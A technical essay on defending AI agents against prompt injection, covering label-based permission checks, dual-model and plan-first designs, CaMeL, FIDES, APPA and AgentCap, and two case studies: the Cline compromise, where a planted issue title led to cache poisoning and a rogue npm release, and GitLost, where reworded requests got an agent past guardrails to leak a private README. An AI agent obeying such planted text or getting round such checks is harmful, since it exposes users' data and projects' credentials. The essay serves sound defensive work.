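A sandbox applies the same limits throughout a run, but the risk changes as the agent reads. Until the mail agent opens its first message, no stranger can have influenced it, so it could safely write to any supplier. Once it has read a customer's complaint, it should be able to do less. Several research systems therefore track what an agent has read and adjust its permissions as it works.

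### Labels and the check before each call

Costa and colleagues set out the basic algorithm. Each item's label records its integrity *i*, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the set *R* of people who may read it. When two items mix, software combines their labels:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (U if either item is U, otherwise T; *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

The harness then repeats four steps:

1. A wrapper around each tool labels the data that the tool returns.
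2. When the data enters the model's context, the harness combines its label with the session's label.
3. The model's next request takes the session's combined label.
4. Before running the request, the harness checks that label against a policy and refuses the call if it fails.

Most of the protection comes from two policies. The integrity policy lets a consequential action, such as a payment, run only if its label is T. The confidentiality policy lets a call send data to a group of people *P* only if *P* ⊆ *R*, so that every recipient may read everything that went into the message.

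Suppose the company applies the integrity policy to refunds and the confidentiality policy to replies. Dana sends a message asking about a late parcel, which also contains a hidden instruction to send her the address of Ben, another customer.

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the session afterwards | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the company's instructions | T; anyone | T; anyone | None needed |
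| Open Dana's message | U; Dana and staff | U; Dana and staff | Allow |
| Look up Dana's order | T; Dana and staff | U; Dana and staff | Allow |
| Send Dana the delivery date | None | U; Dana and staff | Allow, because Dana may read everything in the session |
| Refund Dana £30 | None | U; Dana and staff | Refuse, because the session is untrusted |
| Look up Ben's record | T; Ben and staff | U; staff only | Allow, because nothing leaves the company |
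| Send Dana Ben's address | None | U; staff only | Refuse, because Dana may not read Ben's record |

If the company applied the integrity policy to replies as well, the agent could never answer a customer. The company has to let Dana's message influence the wording of her reply and rely on the confidentiality policy to keep Ben's data out of it.

If the labels are right, these checks work even when an attacker completely fools the model. But they cover only data that a call sends directly. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a little about the secrets it has read. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean refusing almost every outward call once the agent had read a secret. The checks also don't ensure that a reply is true, so Dana may still persuade the agent to write that the company owes her money.

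### Meta's one-way switch

Meta describes a simpler arrangement that doesn't require labeling each item. An agent starts with internet access and no private data. Before it opens an internal system, software turns off its outside communication for the rest of the session.

A manager might use this to compare competitors' delivery charges with the company's own costs. The agent collects the charges from the web, then is disconnected from the internet before it opens the company's accounts and writes the comparison. If a competitor's page contained a planted instruction to send the accounts elsewhere, that instruction would still be in the agent's context, but the agent could no longer send anything. A planted instruction could still distort the comparison.

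Meta explains the switch in a couple of sentences and reports no test of it, so a company has to work out the details. Meta's third property includes changing state as well as communicating, so the agent's access in the second phase should be read-only, except for writing the report. The manager's request must not contain secrets, since the agent could leak them while it is still browsing. The agent also can't return to the web after reading private data, because the data stays in its context. A job that alternates between browsing and reading private data therefore needs several sessions. The mail agent can't use the switch at all, because its last step is to send a message.

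Google's security paper, which Willison reviewed in June 2025, includes a milder version. A policy engine might block an agent from sending external email just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. Willison likes this rule but doubts the paper's idea of changing an agent's permissions to suit each task. The only way he can imagine doing this is with a model, which planted text could influence. Meta's switch avoids the problem because ordinary software can detect when an agent is about to open an internal system.

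### A planner that never reads the mail

An agent could keep its tool access for longer if the model that chooses its actions never saw untrusted text. Willison proposed this dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software passes data between them and gives the privileged model only a name for each piece of text, such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can put `$VAR1` in an email, and the software inserts the real text when it sends the message.

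Planted text therefore can't make the planner call another tool, but it can still change the variable's value. If the planner uses the reader to find an email address in a message and then sends an email to that address, an attacker who planted text in the message can choose the recipient.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including this one, based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

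| Pattern | How it limits planted text | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Lead the model to pick the wrong action, if the text is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
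| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | The planner handles outside text only by name | Change the text behind the name |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a whole program before any outside data arrives | Change the text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes the answer | Influence the query that the model makes first |

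Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a personal email assistant to lose little usefulness by planning in advance, because which actions it takes, and in what order, should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. The company's mail agent is harder to plan for, since a customer's message determines whether the agent should look up an order or explain the returns policy. But there are only a few known tasks, so the reader could pick one from a fixed list for the planner to act on. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025) generalises this idea by letting the planner receive whole numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain an instruction.

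Even with restricted tools, the wording of Dana's message could lead the model to promise her a refund. Context minimisation could also prevent this. After the agent has turned her message into a query about her order, the software could delete the message and have the model write its reply from the order record alone. But the model would lose anything else she had said, such as that she was leaving for a holiday on Thursday.

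### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with data tracking. According to TechSpot, the planner writes its steps in a stripped-down version of Python, and a secure interpreter runs them. The interpreter records where each value came from. If a step would use untrusted data in a sensitive action, such as sending a message, the interpreter can block the step or ask the user. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing "alarmingly little progress" for two and a half years.

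The program is complete before any outside text arrives, so that text can't add a step, though it can still corrupt a permitted one. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent formats today's calendar and emails it to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can change the contents of that email but not its recipient.

Writing the whole program in advance is difficult when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to allow for every window that might open, and its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks.

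The design also depends on correct rules in the interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) rebuilt part of CaMeL's policy in a language with a formally verified interpreter and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The comparison found weaknesses in CaMeL's defences and showed that some kinds of task can't be done unless the developer relaxes the rules. The new language requires the developer to do so explicitly.

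### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built the FIDES planner on the label algorithm. It hides a tool result in a variable only if showing it to the planner would make the session's label more restrictive. The planner therefore receives trusted data directly and can still query an isolated model about the hidden results.

FIDES also labels an answer with its type. A yes or no can convey one bit, a choice from a list can convey a few bits, and free text can convey any amount of information. A policy can then let an untrusted yes or no influence an action while refusing untrusted free text. It can also set a different rule for each part of a call, such as requiring an email's recipient to be trusted but not its body.

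With these features, the mail agent could regain a function that restricted tools took away, writing to the courier about a lost parcel:

1. The harness stores Dana's message in a variable, so the planner's session stays trusted.
2. The planner asks the isolated model whether the message reports a missing parcel. The answer must be yes or no.
3. The harness looks up the verified sender's order. Its number and delivery address have labels that let Dana, staff and the courier read them.
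4. The planner requests a standard enquiry to the courier that includes both fields. The harness checks that the recipient comes from the company's own list and that the courier may read the fields.

If Dana lies, the courier receives a pointless enquiry. Nothing she writes can change its recipient or add another customer's details.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES with its policy checks turned off let 21 through, and with the checks on it stopped them all. The percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them shows the cost:

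| Setting | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic planner with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average completion across the four settings fell from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES, which was still about 8 points higher than the basic planner with the same checks. The paper's introduction gives a much smaller loss, 6.3%, but that figure is for a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with the checks turned off. The guarantee requires the checks, so a company that wants it also has to accept the tasks lost to them. Better models probably reduce that loss, since with o1 FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

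Some failures were intended, such as the many banking tasks that asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A more worrying case was a successful task in which the user asked for a new password if the agent found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were in variables, so GPT-4o looked only at the amounts, decided that a large one was suspicious and changed the password. It broke no rule, because it had read only trusted data, but it had ignored the descriptions it needed to judge the transaction.

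FIDES can't guarantee that permitted content is true. A planted line could make the isolated model return an empty summary, which the planner would then send. A stricter policy could require every value in a call to be trusted, but more tasks would go unfinished.

### How sessions get stuck, and how APPA frees them

Under the basic algorithm, one bad lookup blocks the rest of the job. Once the mail agent has looked up Ben's record, its session contains data that only staff may read, and nothing it reads later can widen that group. The agent then can't tell Dana when her parcel will arrive.

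*GIF* (2026) proposes loosening the labels by measuring how strongly each part of the input influences an action and intervening only when the influence is large. This could lift restrictions on many sessions, but a company would have to choose a threshold, and an attacker might find wording whose measured influence stays below it.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, keep the strict labels and give a blocked agent approved ways to continue. APPA can offer four:

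- **Complete a missing step.** If the policy requires a stock check before a refund, the agent can run it and try again.
- **Get a ruling on one exact call.** A person, a model or ordinary software can permit it. The ruling doesn't change the session's label or apply to any later call.
- **Transform the data.** An approved program can remove the private fields, or establish a label for data that arrived without one.
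- **Use a temporary branch.** A copy of the agent reads the risky material, and the main session's label stays as it was.

The branch starts with the main session's history and label, so the agent can't use it to escape restrictions that already apply. The main agent sets the form of the answer before the branch reads untrusted data, and the form can't include free text. For a public bug report, the answer might be a ticket number, a severity and a component from a fixed list. When the branch finishes, software checks that the answer matches the form and discards everything else the branch read.

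The check can't verify that the answer is true. A planted instruction could make the branch report a trivial bug as critical, and whoever configures APPA must decide whether to treat such values as trusted. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

APPA checks each call against the label the session would have after the call. This matters for a tool that both reads and sends. One test tool read a confidential ledger and emailed it in a single call. A system that checked only the session's label before the call would have allowed it, and would have registered the confidential data only after the email was sent.

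Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA with three models on two sets of tasks, AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks based on known threats to agents, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office workflows. In half the runs, the prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in its data. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On Bench-Corp, the agents completed 88% to 90% of tasks, depending on the model. With permissive policies, they completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. On AgentThreatBench, agents using APPA completed fewer tasks, 64% to 77%.

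The recovery routes account for much of this. Removing the suggested remedies cut one model's completion rate on Bench-Corp from 88% to 35%, and removing branches cut it to 56.5%. Attacks still failed in both cases.

No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs, but the runs repeat 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent runs would be. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.2% if all the runs were independent, and about 7% if the repeats added no information. The paper also reports that FIDES let through 26% to 35% of attacks on Bench-Corp. This doesn't show that FIDES is unsafe, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and acknowledge that the policies left out several of the benchmark's requirements, such as the exact recipient of a message.

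### Refusing combinations of powers

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) enforces a ban on certain combinations of powers, similar to Meta's Rule of Two. An agent must obtain a signed token before each tool call. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. Before issuing a token, the policy engine checks, among other things, whether the new power would form a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in that session. The engine can then stop an agent that has opened sensitive records from contacting outsiders, even though it would allow either power alone.

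AgentCap doesn't encode Meta's rule exactly. It turns a ban on combining three groups of powers into a ban on combining any two, so a company that entered Meta's three properties would get an agent limited to one of them. For an agent that always reads strangers' text, the company could instead forbid combining access to private data with outside communication. The ban would have to last the whole session, because private data stays in the agent's context after the token expires.

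That ban would stop the mail agent from replying about any order, so another AgentCap check suits it better. The company can mark a field such as the recipient as protected, and AgentCap then rejects any value for that field that appears only in untrusted text. The agent could write to the verified sender but not to an address that somebody planted in a message.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the whole system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of planted-instruction attacks:

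| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Loss in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The penalty seems much smaller than with FIDES, but the two tests used different policies and attacks. The results also don't show how much the ban on combinations contributed, because several checks worked together. In a separate test of the ban, AgentCap blocked both forbidden combinations.

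### Tasks that a script can do

Planted text can't mislead a model that never reads it. *Execute-Only Agents* (Tiwari and Williams, 2026) proposes an agent in which no model, not even an isolated one, reads outside data. The model writes a script from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and tests it on invented data. The script then runs on the real data in a sandbox, and its output never returns to the model. If an email contains an order to ignore previous instructions, the script handles that order as a string of characters.

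Tiwari and Williams sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand:

- **20 need only the tool descriptions.** One asks the agent to show the user's unread emails.
- **56 need a script that can guess the data's format.** It might have to find a date in the text of an email.
- **21 need a model to read the data.** They ask for a summary, or for the agent to follow instructions written in ordinary language.

By this count, a script could do 78% of the tasks, ranging from 57% in Slack to 100% in travel. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers had not yet tested the design and a script that guesses a format will sometimes be wrong. Costa and colleagues also sorted the travel tasks, but concluded that every one needed a model to read the results.

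Most customer emails belong with the tasks that need reading. The company could move some out of that group with a web form where a customer selects "Where is my parcel?" and enters an order number. A script can answer that at midnight without a model. The mail agent would then handle only messages that don't fit the form.

### The work of writing labels and policies

All of these guarantees depend on somebody having labelled the data correctly and written the right policy, which is a lot to assume. Some of the attacks that got past AgentCap used a field that nobody had labelled or an argument that the policy didn't protect. Using their own tools, AgentCap's developers also found a mistake in a customer-service policy with only eight powers. Two rules contradicted each other, so the agent could never obtain permission to delete a customer.

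In the FIDES test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it avoided the hardest part of the work, which is deciding which fields to mark without a list of the attacks a company will face.

Models can help write the rules. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts policies from tool descriptions and earlier failures. A solver, a program that searches for logical counterexamples, checks the drafts before administrators confirm them. The solver can find a conflict between rules or a case that breaks a stated requirement, but it can't supply a missing requirement. Letting a model write a new policy for every task is less work, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that Progent, a system that does this, completed 68% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 78% for their handwritten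 policies. Progent often refused legitimate values that its policies didn't allow for.

A company can also add labels gradually. APPA treats data from an unlabelled tool as unknown and lets the agent continue until a sensitive call depends on that data. If no approved program can then establish the label, APPA refuses the call.

The objection is strong for a general assistant with hundreds of tools that change every month, but much weaker for the mail agent, which has three tools and perhaps a dozen kinds of field. The company could begin by marking every field as untrusted and readable only by staff, then relax the labels one at a time as it finds replies that the agent should be able to send. Starting with strict labels is safer because if the company forgets to relax one, a customer has to wait for a clerk, but if it forgets to add a restriction, the agent could send the customer's address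 to a stranger.

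## Unattended agents in public code repositories

An agent is harder to leave unattended in a public code repository than in the company's inbox. On the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or propose a code change. GitHub Actions, the site's automation system, can start a job as soon as either arrives, and many projects now run an agent in that job to sort issues or review changes. A stranger can therefore write the agent's input and decide when it runs. The agent also often has a shell, which the mail agent lacks.

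*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) searched 13,392 automated jobs, called workflows, for places where a stranger's text could steer the agent or later steps. The search flagged 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker. If each confirmed flaw was in a different workflow, about 3.7% of the workflows had one. The true share could be higher, because the researchers checked only the flagged cases and the search may have missed other flaws.

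### How GitHub contains its agents

In 2026 GitHub launched GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets a project's maintainers describe a job in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. The design therefore doesn't rely on the model to resist planted instructions. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes most of the steps in a run:

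1. Before anything runs, a compiler turns the maintainers' text into a fixed GitHub Actions file. It rejects invalid settings and pins third-party components to exact versions. In strict mode, it also refuses to give the agent write permissions or to accept wildcards in the list of permitted sites.
2. When an event such as a new issue arrives, software checks the role of the person who triggered the run. By default, workflows also ignore pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' own copies of the repository.
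3. Software cleans the text of the event. It disables mentions that would notify people, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off very long messages.
4. The agent starts in a container with read-only permissions. A gateway fetches GitHub content for it and withholds items from authors who aren't trusted enough. In public repositories, the default setting admits only content from owners, members and collaborators.
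5. While the agent works, a firewall sends its web traffic through a proxy with an allowlist.
6. If the agent wants to change something on GitHub, it can only put the request in a queue. After it finishes, a separate job has a model examine the queue for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If the model objects, the workflow fails and GitHub publishes nothing.
7. Further jobs, each with permission for a particular kind of change, carry out the approved requests. The maintainers choose which kinds to allow and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run.

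The agent also has no access to secrets. A proxy outside its container holds the API key for the language model and adds it to each request. Code inside the container can presumably still send requests through the proxy, so a hijacked agent could waste the project's model budget, but it couldn't steal the key.

Microsoft (2026) found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which removed keys from the environment of shell commands but didn't confine its file-reading tool in the same way. That tool could read the workflow's Anthropic key and perhaps other credentials, so taking away the agent's shell would not have protected them. Anthropic has since blocked access to the files involved.

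The table below matches GitHub's measures with the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The matching is an interpretation, since GitHub describes its design in other terms.

| Part | Property | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | [B] and [C] | Removes neither, but stops maintainers from loosening some limits |
| Role check and block on forks | [A] untrusted input | Narrows it by limiting who can start a run |
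| Text cleaning | [A] | Narrows it slightly, since ordinary sentences pass through |
| Author filter | [A] | Removes it from fetched content at strict settings |
| No secrets in the container | [B] sensitive access | Narrows it to whatever the agent can read on GitHub |
| Read-only permissions | [C] changing state or communicating | Removes direct changes to the repository |
| Firewall | [C] | Narrows it to listed sites |
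| Scanning job | [C] | Narrows it, as far as a second model's judgement is reliable |
| Write jobs | [C] | Narrow it to permitted kinds and numbers of changes |

The author filter comes closest to removing a whole property, but an agent that sorts strangers' issues can't use it at its default setting. Maintainers can approve individual issues with a label, but somebody has to read each one first. For a busy project, they would have to lower the filter's threshold and accept untrusted input.

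The filter may also miss the text of the triggering event if a workflow copies it straight into the prompt. As GitHub describes it, the gateway filters what the agent fetches with its tools, while the event's text goes through the cleaning step. Maintainers should test this with an issue from an outside account before they rely on the filter.

### Whether this agent is execution-free

GitHub's agent can run compilers, scripts and tests in its container and contact permitted sites, which puts it on the fifth rung of the ladder. GitHub claims only that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository.

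That limit helps, but how much depends on what happens to the agent's output. If the maintainers allow pull requests, a write job may publish code that a stranger has influenced, and automatic tests may then run it with credentials that the agent never had. The maintainers can prevent this by running those tests without credentials or requiring a person to start them.

The scanning job reduces the risk but isn't fully independent of the agent. By default it uses the same AI engine, and it receives the agent's prompt, which may include the planted text. GitHub lets maintainers add conventional scanners, for example to look for keys in a proposed change. These are worth adding because they don't interpret the text as instructions.

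### The Cline compromise

Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs, used a much less restricted workflow. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up Claude to respond to every new issue through Anthropic's GitHub Action. Later that month, the security researcher Adnan Khan discovered how to exploit the workflow. He describes the flaw in *Clinejection* (2026).

The attack came through the issue's title, which any GitHub user could write and which the workflow copied into the prompt. The agent had a shell, could edit files and could browse the web. Its GitHub permissions looked modest, since it could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 had resisted most single attacks in Gray Swan's test, but it ran Khan's code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he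 made.

Cline had no barrier between the issue-sorting job and the job that published its nightly test version. Both could access the same cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages between jobs to save time. An attacker who ran code in the issue-sorting job could replace packages in the cache. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code, which could access Cline's publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish ordinary releases. The agent's total reach therefore included the sixth rung, though nobody had given it a publishing credential.

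Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach the company. After 39 days without a substantive reply, he published his findings. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of what followed. The company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens.

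On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) rated the overall impact as low. Cline was lucky, because the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole users' passwords.

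It isn't certain that this attacker got in through the issue-sorting agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states that he found Khan's test before Khan published it and then got in through the agent. Khan found failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that suggest somebody had tampered with the cache. He calls the agent the most obvious way in, but says the entry point is unclear.

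Cline removed the agent workflows and stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that links each release to a specific workflow run. Staff now have to verify that an old credential has stopped working instead of trusting a management page. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in such an agent workflow is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". He says future automation at Cline will be read-only and have no shell, which sacrifices little because sorting issues doesn't require running anything.

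### GitLost

The second case involved GitHub Agentic Workflows itself. On 6 July 2026 Noma Security, which sells security software for AI agents, disclosed an attack it named GitLost. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and replied with a comment. The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

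In a public repository, Levi's team opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the README, a project's introductory file, from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but after repeated attempts Levi got past them with a small change of wording. The team used Noma's own test repositories, so the demonstration shows that the leak was possible but is not evidence that an attacker had stolen anyone's code.

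The setup lacked a limit on what the agent could read. By default, GitHub lets the agent's tools read only the current repository and public ones. To include other private repositories, the owner must supply an access token that covers them, according to GitHub's FAQ. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* therefore attributes GitLost to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording, whereas Noma calls it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product.

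Expert Insights gives the better account of the cause, but GitHub could do more to prevent the problem. The compiler already rejects some dangerous settings. It could also reject, or at least warn about, any workflow that accepts strangers' issues, can read private repositories and posts public comments. The compiler may not be able to determine exactly which repositories a token covers, but it could require maintainers to list them.

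Most of the other layers would probably not have stopped this leak even if they had worked as GitHub describes. Read-only permissions were enough to fetch the file. The firewall had nothing to block, because the data left through GitHub. A single comment was a permitted output, and a README may contain none of the keys or malicious code that the scanning job looks for. The author filter might have removed a stranger's issue, but this issue had started the run, so it may have reached the agent unfiltered.

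A confidentiality policy like the one in Costa and colleagues' system would fit the case much better. Once the agent had read a private repository, software would block any public comment from it, whatever its content. GitHub announced in *Under the hood* that it planned controls based on whether data comes from a public or private repository. Until such a control is in place, owners can set the agent's tools to read only the current repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* points out that filtering can only narrow the access that a workflow's tokens already give. Owners should therefore also limit the token to that repository, so that a mistake in the filter can't expose another.

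InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) lists similar advice from Noma, including minimal permissions and limits on what an agent may disclose in public. Noma also recommends cleaning or isolating users' text before the model reads it. Cleaning alone is a weaker defence here because the planted request was in plain English, with nothing that software could safely strip out.

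GitHub's response is less clear than Cline's. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma published its findings with GitHub's knowledge. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub did not answer questions from The Register and had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation. Callahan's *GitLost* (2026), on Forkast, later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had not issued a security advisory. Forkast appears to use AI writers, so that report needs confirmation from GitHub.

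### Three ways to build an issue sorter

Suppose a project receives 50 issues a day and wants an agent to sort them overnight. The maintainers could give it very different powers for the same job:

| Design | What the agent can do | Rule of Two | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Choose labels from a fixed list for the issue it has just read | [A], with [C] narrowed to labels | May run unattended |
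| Comments, one repository | Read one public repository and post one comment on the issue | [A], with [C] narrowed to one comment | May run unattended if it can read nothing private |
| Shell and publishing credentials | Run commands where it can reach the keys for publishing releases | [A], [B] and [C] | Should not run, even with supervision |

#### Labels only

The model needs no tools in this design. Ordinary software gives it the issue, checks that its answer is on the list and applies the label. GitHub's team uses an agent that reads and labels every new issue, so the arrangement is practical.

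Labels can still carry a little data. If the agent may apply any combination of 12 labels, its choice can convey up to 12 bits per issue, and an attacker can open as many issues as GitHub allows. The agent should therefore have no access to private data, which it doesn't need.

The maintainers also have to check what else each label triggers. If a label starts a release or a test with credentials, an agent that can apply the label can start it too. The list of labels the agent may apply should exclude any such label, as well as the approval label that lets outside content through GitHub's author filter. If the agent could apply the approval label, a stranger might persuade it to approve an issue the stranger wrote.

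#### Comments with access to one repository

An agent that can comment is more useful because it can ask for a missing version number or point out duplicate bug reports. If it can read only a public repository and has no secrets, a planted instruction can't make it reveal anything private.

However, a public repository may have private material attached. Khan first reported Cline's flaw through a private reporting channel on Cline's public repository. An agent that could read such reports might reveal an unfixed flaw in a comment, so its token must not give it access to them.

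A planted instruction could still make the agent recommend a malicious package under the project's name. GitHub can remove links from the agent's output, but that doesn't stop the agent from naming a package. For common questions, the maintainers could have the agent choose from replies they have written. They should also make sure that other agents don't trust this agent's comments just because they come from the project's account.

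With those limits, the agent can reasonably run overnight. Maintainers can see and delete a bad comment, though people may have read it by then. A project whose users handle money or medical records may want a person to review the comments first.

#### Shell and publishing credentials

The decision table requires supervision for this combination. Even supervised use isn't worthwhile for sorting issues, because a maintainer who reviewed every command would spend more time on approvals than on the issues, and she might see nothing wrong with a request to install a package that looks helpful.

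The one good reason to want a shell is to check whether a reported bug is real. The maintainers can give that task to a separate agent in a disposable sandbox with no credentials, no network and no cache shared with other jobs. That agent should return only "reproduced", "not reproduced" or "unclear". An attacker who planted an instruction could falsify the answer but couldn't use this agent to reach the release system.

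### What a stranger can still do

Even the labels-only agent gives strangers some influence. An attacker can write an issue that gets a trivial complaint labelled "critical", or make a competitor's feature request look like a duplicate. If he can add a comment that the agent reads, he might also get a report of a serious security flaw labelled as a question. These errors are easy to reverse but not always easy to notice, and a flaw can do harm while its report is mislabelled. The maintainers should therefore give security reports a separate route that a person monitors, and check a sample of the agent's labels each week.

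Strangers can also open issues in bulk. Each issue starts a run, which costs the project money for the model and adds to the list that people have to read. GitHub's cap on outputs helps less here because it applies to each run, and strangers control the number of runs. With a cap of one comment per run, a thousand fake issues could still produce a thousand comments. The project also needs a daily limit that counts only issues from new or unknown accounts. If the limit covered everyone, an attacker could use it up early in the day and leave genuine users' reports unsorted until the next day.
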